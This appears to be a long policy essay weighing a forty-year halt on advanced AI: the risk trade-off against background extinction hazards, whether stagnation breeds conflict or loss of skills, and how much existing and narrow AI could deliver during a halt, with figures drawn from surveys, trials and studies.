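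Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running an AI model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one. Slowing development leaves the total danger from training unchanged and adds months of danger from running models. A pause removes the danger from training while it lasts, but people who keep using existing models are still exposed to the danger of running them.

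A temporary halt therefore postpones the most feared risk, and it improves humanity's chances only if advanced AI is safer to build afterwards. That depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that first devotes its computers to safety research, and delays development by at most a year, can reduce this to 8 percent even if the research is only about as productive as the plan requires. Gan takes the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

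If research is that productive, most of a forty-year halt is unnecessary. If it is much less productive, a long halt may be the only way to make AI safe, or it may not work at all. A halt under the MIRI treaty would also differ from Gan's delay, in which a company uses a very large and growing amount of computing power for safety research.

### What a forty-year halt would have to achieve

Suppose that without a halt, advanced AI would arrive now. It would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and if it went well, it would end all other existential risks. Humanity's chance of survival without a halt would then be 90 percent.

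If the other risks amount to 0.1 percent a year, they add up to 3.9 percent over forty years. The halt improves humanity's chances only if

0.961 × (1 − AI risk after the halt) > 0.90

so the AI risk has to fall below about 6.3 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

| Hazard from other sources, per year | Total over 40 years | AI risk must fall from 10% to below | AI risk must fall from 50% to below |
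|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 49.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| 0.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 45.8% |
| 1% | 33% | Impossible | 25.4% |

If the starting AI risk is 50 percent, a forty-year halt lowers the total risk of catastrophe even if it makes AI only slightly safer, unless the yearly risk from other causes is extremely high. If the starting AI risk is 10 percent, the result depends heavily on that background risk, and above 0.26 percent a year the halt would raise total risk even if it made AI perfectly safe. If the starting AI risk is below 3.9 percent, the same is true at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year.

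The assumption that successful AI would end all other risks favors the objectors. If successful AI removed only half of a 0.1 percent hazard, AI risk would have to fall only to about 8.2 percent to justify the wait. If it removed none, any reduction in AI risk would be enough, because humanity would face the other dangers either way.

Other omissions make the case for a halt look stronger. The hazard might rise during the forty years as biotechnology spreads, or if stagnant societies lost knowledge or became more prone to conflict. If the halt had a 2 percent chance of becoming permanent, and that counted as a catastrophe, the AI risk would have to fall below 4.4 percent instead of 6.3 percent.

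### When waiting stops paying

The forty-year calculation treats the length of the halt as fixed, but governments could end it whenever that seemed best. Gan credits Binder and Bostrom with a condition that compares the safety gained by waiting with the exposure it adds. If the background hazard is *h* and AI built in year *t* would go well with probability *p*(*t*), then humanity's chance of a good outcome is

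e^(−*ht*) × *p*(*t*)

Waiting improves the overall chance of a good outcome as long as the relative yearly increase in *p*, the chance that AI goes well, exceeds *h*, the yearly background hazard. If *h* is 0.1 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises *p* from 90 to 90.2 percent, but not if it raises *p* only to 90.05 percent.

Binder's rule gives an exact date if AI risk falls by a constant percentage every year. The table shows how long governments should wait if the risk starts at 10 percent.

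| Yearly fall in AI risk | Background hazard 0.01% | Background hazard 0.1% | Background hazard 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 231 years | 10 years | No wait |
| 2% | 149 years | 37 years | No wait |
| 5% | 77 years | 32 years | No wait |
| 10% | 44 years | 22 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 9 years | 6 years | 3 years |

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, a wait of several decades is best when safety research makes slow but steady progress. A shorter wait is better if research is very productive, because AI soon becomes safe enough to build, or if it achieves almost nothing, because waiting then only exposes people to other dangers. If research moved as fast as in Gan's scenario, where the danger can halve every 2.9 months, the best wait would be about two years.

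The rule is based only on humanity's survival, so it gives no weight to deaths from disease or old age during the wait. In his timing model, Bostrom instead considers mainly people alive today and explicitly leaves out the question of which date would minimize existential risk.

### How large is the background hazard?

The figure of 0.1 percent a year is an assumption the economist Nicholas Stern used in a 2007 review of climate economics. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks it is at least ten times too high. The post adds that a nuclear war might kill most people but leave survivors who could last a very long time. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes matter even less over forty years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

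Clancy's work provides better estimates for one of the largest dangers, engineered viruses. He originally asked whether faster science does more good than harm. Leaving out extinction, he estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Engineered pandemics would outweigh the benefits only if they raised yearly mortality by more than about 0.15 percentage points, and forecasters expect a far smaller increase.

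Clancy's forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks, often for dozens of hours. Half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. His calculations from their answers show that the two groups still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. The last column uses the same 10 percent starting risk from AI as before.

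| Group | Yearly extinction risk from engineered viruses | Total over 40 years | AI risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 0.006% | 9.99% |
| Experts | 0.02286% | 0.9% | 9.2% |

These figures leave out nuclear war and dangers nobody has thought of, so the total hazard must be higher. But they make 0.1 percent look more like a cautious upper estimate than a central one, at least for extinction. Nobody can check such forecasts. The experts' figure is about 140 times the superforecasters', and Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

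For people who value the distant future, even small extinction risks can outweigh the benefits of science. Clancy finds that, with the experts' figure, pausing science would be better if humanity's future beyond the dangerous period were worth more than 100 to 500 years of today's global well-being. The threshold rises to at least 20,000 to 100,000 years with the superforecasters' figure.

In most of Clancy's report, the danger from engineered viruses ends only when something like transformative AI changes the world. If that is right, a halt that stopped AI but let biology continue would prolong the danger for decades. Clancy also considers whether ordinary science could end it. Research responded quickly to AIDS, and about 5 percent of papers published after May 2020 were related to Covid-19. Expert forecasts, which Clancy adjusts to exclude a transformation by AI, put the yearly chance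 of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity at 0.18 percent in the 2020s, 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13 percent in the second half of the century. So the experts seem to expect a halted world to become safer eventually, although a halt that began now would include the most dangerous decades.

### Is the danger temporary?

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned how to avoid it. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is poorly supported. Thorstad's models are meant to challenge the belief that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, but they also show how much the harm from a halt depends on the hypothesis.

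If the risk is 20 percent in every century forever, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries. A halt can't reduce its chance of surviving forever, which is already zero. If the risk is 20 percent a century for only two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards, humanity can expect to last about 641 centuries. A halt that adds forty years to the dangerous period reduces that figure to about 586. A halt therefore does long-run harm only if the world is dangerous now and will later become much safer. Estimates near 20 percent include the risk from AI, which Ord considers the largest, so the danger remaining during a halt would be lower.

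According to a forum summary of his paper, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, but objects that an early version of the model attributed the risk to consumption. The most worrying dangers seem to come from new technology, and consuming less might not reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model, in which technology itself raises the hazard, withstands this criticism. It does address the point about consumption, but its conclusion still depends on safety spending being able to reduce the danger from any future technology, and nobody knows whether it can.

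Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that advancing all progress by a year is valuable if humanity's end date stays the same, because people then get an extra year at the highest level they ever reach. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity loses a year instead. By the same reasoning, a forty-year halt would take away forty years of humanity's most advanced life if the end date is fixed, but would add forty years at roughly today's level if humanity will end when it invents something it cannot control. Ord thinks we know too little about how progress affects extinction to assume that faster progress is good, and would rather change which kinds of progress come first.

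MacAskill is more worried about stagnation. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stops and can only be safe at the top. He is concerned about stagnation that lasts for centuries because populations shrink and ideas become harder to find. A forty-year halt would be short by comparison, and it would be worthwhile if people used it to find a safer way to develop AI. But if the population and the number of researchers shrank during the halt, progress might be harder to restart afterwards.

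## Whether stagnant societies become more conflict-prone or lose knowledge

A forty-year halt would be more dangerous if the yearly risk of catastrophe rose while it lasted. That could happen if slow growth made people more hostile to one another, or if shrinking workforces lost the skills to make things everyone depends on.

### Growth and tolerance

The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth makes societies more tolerant, more democratic and more generous to the poor, and that stagnation does the opposite. He reasoned that people judge their incomes partly against their own past and partly against their neighbors' incomes. People care less about who is ahead while nearly everyone is doing better than before, but when incomes stand still, they can feel richer only by overtaking someone else.

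History fits Friedman's theory only loosely. The Great Depression helped Hitler to power, but in the United States it led to the New Deal, which Friedman treats as an exception. Italy's output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Populist parties did well there, yet Italy remained a democracy and introduced civil unions for same-sex couples in 2016. Ethiopia's economy grew by about 9 percent a year in the 2010s, but a civil war that began in 2020 may have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Wilkinson, reviewing Friedman's book under the same title, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, admires the scholarship but calls the theory fragile.

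Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) test a related idea more precisely in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents on zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gains come at the expense of others. They asked whether this is true of rich and poor, ethnic groups, citizens and noncitizens, and countries that trade with each other, and combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. Younger Americans score higher than older ones, and they grew up when the incomes of the poorer half of the country were growing much more slowly. But they might score higher simply because they are young.

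To separate age from growth, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks one such question in many countries. Among 91,029 people, each extra percentage point of yearly growth during a person's first twenty years was associated with a score about 0.004 lower. The effect is tiny. People who grew up with 1 percent yearly growth instead of 5 would score about 0.015 higher. In the American survey, the gap between immigrants and otherwise similar people from long-settled families was about three times as large.

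The true effect of stagnation could be larger, because this method compares people of different ages within the same country. It would not detect a rise in zero-sum thinking that a long slump caused among young and old alike.

Zero-sum thinking also has mixed political effects. Americans who score high on measures of it favor more redistribution and universal health care, which might make it easier to raise taxes for pensions. But they want tighter limits on immigration, which would keep out workers that an aging country needs. Chinoy and colleagues found less zero-sum thinking in families that had moved up relative to others, and little sign that moving down makes people more zero-sum. Some families can still move up relative to others when the economy isn't growing, so a halt would not remove this source of optimism.

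If Friedman is right, tolerance depends on whether ordinary people's incomes rise. If growth stayed at 1 percent during a halt, most people would still end up richer than their parents. And if nearly all the gains from advanced AI went to the owners of capital, as in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, the growth from AI might do little for tolerance.

### Do aging countries fight less?

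Population aging slows growth, but it may also make war less likely. *Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful and Young Societies are Conflict Prone* (Brooks, Brooks et al., 2019) found that the likelihood of conflict between countries is about a quarter to a third below its peak once a country's median age passes 30. Countries with older populations have fewer potential soldiers and have to pay them more, while pensions leave less money for the army. Old people are also less likely to support wars, and parents with few children may be less willing to risk losing one.

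Cincotta (2019), in *Article Review 126*, accepts the statistical pattern but notes that such conflicts are rare at any median age. Even at the peak, near a median age of 20, a country has only about 4 chances in 1,000 of a conflict each year. Over forty years, that adds up to a risk of about 15 percent, compared with 10 or 11 percent for an older country. Cincotta also doubts that anyone can tell which of the proposed causes is responsible. Countries tend to become stable democracies at a median age of about 29, and democracies rarely fight each other, so democracy could explain some of the peace among older countries.

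*The Coming Pax Geriatrica* (Haas 2025) extends the argument to the great powers. East Asia will have 42 percent fewer people aged 18 to 23 in 2050 than in 2020. Countries become much less likely to start military disputes once social spending passes 25 percent of the government's budget, and rich countries already average nearly 21 percent. If this is right, the budget strain that critics of a halt worry about could make war less likely. Slow growth might help too, since countries historically started more disputes as their economies grew, according to research by Harrison and Wolf that Haas cites.

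Armies short of soldiers could use drones and other machines instead. Haas thinks this has limits, because occupying territory takes many people, and American drones need at least as many staff as piloted aircraft. More capable AI might remove those limits. A halt that covered military AI would therefore preserve one reason to expect older countries to fight less.

The pattern has clear exceptions, such as Russia, whose median age was about 40 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Haas replies that a shortage of good soldiers has made the war harder to win, which may discourage other countries, but the shortage did not stop Russia from invading. A shortage of soldiers also does little to prevent nuclear war, since launching missiles takes very few people. Aging is therefore better evidence for fewer ordinary wars than for a lower risk of human extinction.

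### When a rising power slows down

Leaders who expect their country to get weaker may decide to fight while they still can. Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* looks at nearly a dozen great powers of the past 150 years that grew by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade and then saw their growth rate fall by half or more over the next. None quietly accepted slower growth, and most cracked down on dissent at home and expanded abroad.

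But expansion here includes actions short of war. After its boom ended in the 1970s, Japan bought foreign companies and built up its military but did not invade any country. Beckley finds that the violent cases, including Japan in the 1930s and Nazi Germany, were authoritarian states that heavily controlled their economies and were losing access to foreign markets.

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011), by contrast, found that declining great powers were less likely than other great powers to start disputes. It studied eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by economic output and stayed at the lower rank for at least five years. According to the Belfer Center's summary, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, these powers were 26 percent less likely to start a dispute, war broke out near the change in rank in one to four cases, and between eleven and fifteen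 of the powers cut back their commitments.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because being overtaken is different from coming to the end of a boom. Britain was overtaken by the United States but had never grown as fast as interwar Japan. Both samples are also very small, and a single world war could outweigh all the peaceful cases.

China best fits Beckley's description because its growth fell from about 15 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019. This slowdown began long before any halt, but a halt would remove one possible way to reverse it. The danger Beckley describes comes when a boom ends, so it should be greatest in the first decade or two of a halt. A treaty could increase the danger for any major power that refused to join, because the MIRI draft would restrict that country's access to chips, and Beckley counts closing markets among the warning signs. In an interview with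 Tufts Now (2026), Beckley said that a world without rising powers could be either more or less peaceful, and he cited Germany and Japan as countries with older populations and little interest in military adventures.

### How small populations lose skills

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while mainlanders across the strait had hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians had lost valuable skills because too few people were left to learn from one another. The best evidence comes from bone tools. One site had one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onwards.

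In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few are lucky or inventive and do better. If *loss* is how far a typical copy falls short and *spread* is how much the copies vary, then in each generation

change in average skill = −*loss* + *spread* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

A larger group of learners is more likely to include somebody who improves on the teacher, and that person becomes the next generation's teacher. If the group is too small, even the best learner is usually worse than the teacher, and the skill decays. The table shows how many learners it takes to maintain a skill.

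| Difficulty of the skill (*loss* divided by *spread*) | Smallest group that can maintain it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 10 | 12,367 |

A few thousand islanders could therefore keep or even improve simple skills while losing the hardest ones. This matches the archaeological record in Tasmania, where some stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared.

The evidence for other losses is weaker. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which most archaeologists take to mean that people stopped fishing. Henrich mentions another explanation, that the bones came from seals' stomachs and the Tasmanians may never have fished. Some archaeologists reject any link between population size and technology, while supporters say these critics ignore a good deal of evidence for it. People may also abandon a tool because it is no longer worth making.

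Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the model gives little reason to worry about a population of billions. The number of learners enters only through its logarithm, so if the world's population fell from eight billion to four billion, the hardest skill it could maintain would drop only from 23.4 to 22.7 on the table's scale. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) also note that large populations are less likely to lose technology by chance. Writing helps preserve knowledge too, because a text stays the same however many people learn from it.

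### Could an industrial society forget?

However, perhaps only a few hundred of the world's eight billion people can teach someone how to make a particular chemical or machine part, and some of what they know isn't written down.

The United States lost the ability to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that it used in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the warheads, the plant was gone, few records of the process survived, and almost all the people who understood it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the product was faulty. They eventually discovered that the process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern cleaning removed. The original makers hadn't known the impurity was essential. Production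 resumed in 2008 after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs.

The United States lost the skill because it stopped making the material and its experts grew old. Its population was growing throughout, so depopulation can't have been the cause. It recovered the skill because it had plenty of other chemists and engineers and was willing to pay. In a shrinking economy, more factories would close for lack of customers, and fewer engineers would be available to restart them. I expect a world that halted AI would lose some specialized skills this way, but a general loss of industrial knowledge within forty years seems very unlikely, because many countries hold most of that knowledge and would keep using it.

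A halt would itself stop some kinds of work for longer than a career. After forty years, nearly everyone who had trained a large AI model would have retired, and so would many designers of advanced chips. Supporters of the halt might welcome this because it would make secret projects harder. But the people who eventually lifted the halt would have to relearn much of the subject, including practical safety lessons that nobody had written down.

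### Hanson on shrinking economies

Robin Hanson argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that falling populations threaten progress even if nobody forgets anything. The easiest inventions come first, which should slow innovation, but richer societies with better technology find it easier to invent. Historically, these two effects have roughly cancelled out, so he concludes that the rate of innovation depends on the size of the economy. If the world economy shrinks to half its peak, people will make at most half as many typical innovations a year, and innovation eventually "grinds to a halt".

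A reader objected that this shows innovation slowing, not stopping. Hanson replied with a simple model in which total innovation is proportional to all economic activity so far. In a shrinking economy, each year adds a smaller fraction to that total. If the economy had grown by 3 percent a year for a very long time and then began to shrink by 1 percent a year, innovation would add 1 percent a year to the total after forty years of decline and 0.4 percent after a century. So Hanson is right about the eventual outcome, but reaching it would take a very long time.

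Economic decline would also start later than population decline, because total output shrinks only when the population falls faster than output per person grows. Japan's economy, for example, grew slowly for decades while its workforce shrank.

Hanson adds that a smaller market makes it harder to pay fixed costs. If a chip factory costs $20 billion and makes 100 million chips over its lifetime, each chip has to bring in $200 to cover that cost. With half as many customers, each has to bring in $400. Companies would then keep patching old systems they would once have replaced. This is a good reason to expect less innovation in industries with expensive factories, though companies could partly offset the smaller market by sharing factories across more countries.

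In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson expects the population to peak in perhaps thirty years and innovation not to recover for many centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives before the decline goes too far. A forty-year halt would end only about a decade after that peak, when there should still be plenty of engineers to build that AI. A halt of a century or more would be much riskier.

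### Theories of collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers or irrigation works. All of these take resources, and the returns diminish. A kingdom that uses a tenth of its harvest to feed soldiers might save a fifth of the harvest from raiders, but using a second tenth might save hardly anything more. Eventually people give up so much for so little benefit that they have no reserves left for a crisis, and many of them come to prefer a simpler life.

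Rome is one of Tainter's main examples. Its early conquests paid for themselves with plunder, but later emperors had to fund the defense of long borders from ordinary farming. They paid their soldiers partly by reducing the silver content of the coins, which fell from nearly 100 percent under Augustus to less than 5 percent by about 270. Tainter also uses modern research as an example of diminishing returns, so declining research productivity fits the theory well.

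Diminishing returns don't have to end in collapse. A government can stop hiring officials when the next one would cost more than their work is worth. For collapse, Tainter's theory also requires problems that keep getting worse and a society that can't cut its spending. Aging could be such a problem, but Japan's pension reform shows that a government can reduce the benefits it has promised. Complexity is also hard to measure, which makes it easy to fit the theory to any past collapse.

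Statistical comparisons of old states are weak evidence about the modern economy. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (Scheffer et al., 2023) analyzed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose during its first two centuries and then leveled off. But a state can end when a neighbor conquers it or a new dynasty takes over, even if most people keep farming as before. Those states were also close to subsistence, so a few bad harvests could ruin them. A rich country can lose half its income and still feed everyone, though unlike a Roman village, it depends on distant suppliers.

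The end of the Soviet Union is a more useful comparison, because it was an industrial state with nuclear weapons whose growth had been fading for years. After the breakup in 1991, Russia's output fell by about 40 percent over the decade, and life expectancy for men dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. It was a disaster, but the population fell only slightly, and growth returned after 1998. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory by 1996. But Russia could sell oil to a growing world economy and buy what it no longer made, which would have been impossible if every other large economy had been failing at the same time.

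## What existing and narrow AI could supply during a halt

Supporters of a halt often argue that existing general models and better narrow systems would provide most of what people want from AI. If so, these systems could offset a good part of the damage from aging and weaker research during a halt.

### How far businesses lag behind the technology

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0 percent of American business establishments used AI in the latest Census Bureau survey, and that 28.2 percent expected to be using it within six months. In computing and publishing, the share was above 60 percent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the same survey up to October and finds that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49.

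About a year ago, 18 percent of all businesses used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. If adoption continued at its pace since then, every business would use AI in roughly ten more years, though the last adopters usually take much longer. Most use is also shallow, as 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

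Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organizations regularly use AI, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that more than a third of the survey's respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

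Profits have lagged too. In the McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added to their organization's operating profit. That share was the same a year earlier, even though more organizations were now using AI on a large scale.

One explanation is that companies have to reorganize before a new tool pays off. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* compares AI to the electric motor, which helped factories only a little until owners redesigned their floor plans decades later. The economist Aakash Kalyani told Fortune (2026) that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread. If AI is similar, the benefits of today's models would keep arriving through much of a halt. A halt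 might even encourage companies to reorganize, since the tool they rebuilt their work around would still be the best available in ten years.

The other explanation is that the models aren't reliable enough, and waiting won't fix that. The blog post *Lab vs. Life* explains the view of Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that developers improve AI mainly by learning from failures in real use. Under a halt, companies would still discover those failures, but developers could do little to train a better model and would have to work around them with ordinary software and human checks.

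### What wider use would add

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates the long-run gain for the American economy by multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × labor costs saved × labor's share of income

One estimate is that generative AI could do work worth about 40 percent of GDP, but that businesses would find it worthwhile to automate only 23 percent of that work. AI would therefore affect just under 10 percent of the economy, rising to 15 percent over two decades. Companies that use it would save 25 percent of labor costs on the affected work at first and 40 percent later. On these assumptions, productivity would be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth would peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fade as companies ran out of new uses for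 AI.

Under a halt, the saving might stay at 25 percent because general models would stop improving. The same formula then gives a total gain of about 2.3 percent. But both inputs look too low for the models of late 2026. The 25 percent comes from studies of much weaker tools, and the 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, which is a poor guide to the cost of automating office work.

Anthropic comes closer to modeling a halt, because its estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year assumes that AI models stay as they were in late 2025 and that the whole American economy adopts them within ten years. Its researchers asked Claude, the company's own model, to judge how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. Claude's answers implied a time saving of about 80 percent, but this figure leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the results outside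 the conversation.

Anthropic has since measured how often Claude fails. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that allowing for failures lowers the estimate to 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 if the tasks AI does not speed up become bottlenecks. The lowest range is the most believable, since bottlenecks are common and Anthropic has no reason to understate what its product can do. At that rate, AI would raise productivity by 6 to 8 percent over ten years.

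The gains would also be smaller in care work, which an aging country needs more of. Arnon estimates that generative AI could automate 75.5 percent of the tasks in office and administrative work, but only 15.5 percent in healthcare support. Some office workers whose tasks were automated could retrain as carers.

### Discoveries by released and unreleased models

None of these estimates includes the research that existing models can do. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited the main ideas entirely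 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has released. The researchers checked and simplified the result.

In December, Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about whether every transformation of a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The solution is a counterexample, so the answer is no. An internal Anthropic model found it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026).

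A halt that let people keep "existing models" would clearly allow GPT-6.2 Astra, but it might not allow Anthropic's internal model. Governments could let the company release it, or they could prohibit its use because they fear the strongest models most. How much research people could do during a halt therefore depends on whether it allows every model companies have built or only those they have released.

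Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof within minutes or hours. When a model proposes a new battery material, somebody still has to make the battery and charge it a thousand times. Even in mathematics, a frozen model would presumably slow down once it had solved the problems within its reach, though better software and more computing time would extend that reach.

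### Narrow AI and the steps it can't speed up

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Drug designers use these shapes to look for molecules that will stick to a protein and block it. But researchers can't tell from a shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient, and about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials still fail.

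Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, shows how much of drug development comes after the molecule is found. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule, which took about 18 months from around 2019. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 milliliters of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Insilico Medicine (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, announced the start of the final trial in September, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four more years if all goes well. The whole process would then take more than ten years, and choosing the protein and molecule in a single day would have shortened it by only about 18 months.

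Drugs developed with advanced AI would still have to go through the same clinical trials, so a halt might slow medical progress less than people expect. The best hope of faster progress is to choose drugs that are less likely to fail in trials. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Advanced AI might be much better at choosing them, but narrow AI could also help.

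*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial of AI in breast cancer screening that followed about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent, which would help a country short of doctors.

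The trial began enrolling women in 2021, so the software was several years old when the results appeared. Hospitals could adopt it throughout a halt without further progress in AI. They would still need people to perform the scans, biopsies and operations. Nobody knows yet whether using the software will reduce deaths among women.

Existing AI can also improve weather forecasts. Google's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional model on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. But it needs a description of the current weather to start from, which forecasters get from satellites, balloons and conventional models. Small errors in that description grow until, after about two weeks, nobody can predict the weather on a particular day, and a better model cannot do much to extend that limit.

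Some narrow systems work less well in practice than in tests. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Existing and narrow AI could save many lives without adding much to economic growth. In RAND simulations of a world limited to assistive tools, Sytsma finds that the economy in 2045 is on average only 3 percent larger than it would be without AI. Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that economic output is a poor measure of the value of detecting cancer early.

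### Aguirre's tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to allow much more than narrow AI. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre separates three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at one task but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is intelligent and autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot is intelligent and general but acts only when instructed. Aguirre would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter as the properties combine, but not systems that are strong in all three. Aguirre calls the permitted systems tool AI. The essay suggests capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, so general models could keep improving for a while.

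Autonomy is the weak point because it depends largely on how people use a model. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with a short program that carries out its answers, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Sytsma cites the writer Gwern's argument that agents will outperform tools at most tasks, which gives businesses a reason to make this change. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 percent of large organizations were already using agents at scale in 2026, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Regulators would therefore have to police how millions of customers use a model as well as how its developer trained it.

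### Three hard cases

Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), at Yale and Google, took Gemma 2, a general language model trained on text and code, and trained it further on records of gene activity in more than 50 million cells. The resulting model, C2S-Scale, predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make some tumors more visible to the immune system, and tests on human cells supported the prediction. C2S-Scale has a narrow purpose, but Gemma 2's original training took about twice the computation that the MIRI treaty would allow. A regulator could require biologists to start from biological data alone, but their model would then lack what Gemma 2 learned from ordinary text, including scientific writing.

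Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an automated theorem prover, takes a mathematical statement and searches for a proof that a computer can check. People can state a great many problems as mathematics, so AlphaProof may be less safe and narrow than it looks, even though it can't send emails or persuade anyone. The same prover might show that a hospital's software has no security flaws or find a cheaper way to train AI. Governments could reasonably allow provers and restrict work on AI training methods, but they would have to watch which questions people asked.

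*A coding agent* has one kind of task, writing software, but software can do almost any office job and can run experiments on AI itself. A good coding agent has all three of Aguirre's properties, so new ones could not count as narrow under a serious halt. Halting their development would be expensive. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents.

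The case of the coding agent suggests that regulators should test whether a system can do AI research, whatever its makers call it. Such a test would probably allow the biology model and might allow an ordinary theorem prover. But each lenient decision would make the halt more like a slowdown, increasing both the benefits and the danger.

### How many years of growth?

Narrow AI would keep improving during a halt, but more slowly than if general AI were also advancing. Engineers increasingly use general models to write code, prepare data and search the literature, and some narrow models, such as C2S-Scale, are built from general ones. Existing general models would remain available for this work, but better ones would not arrive.

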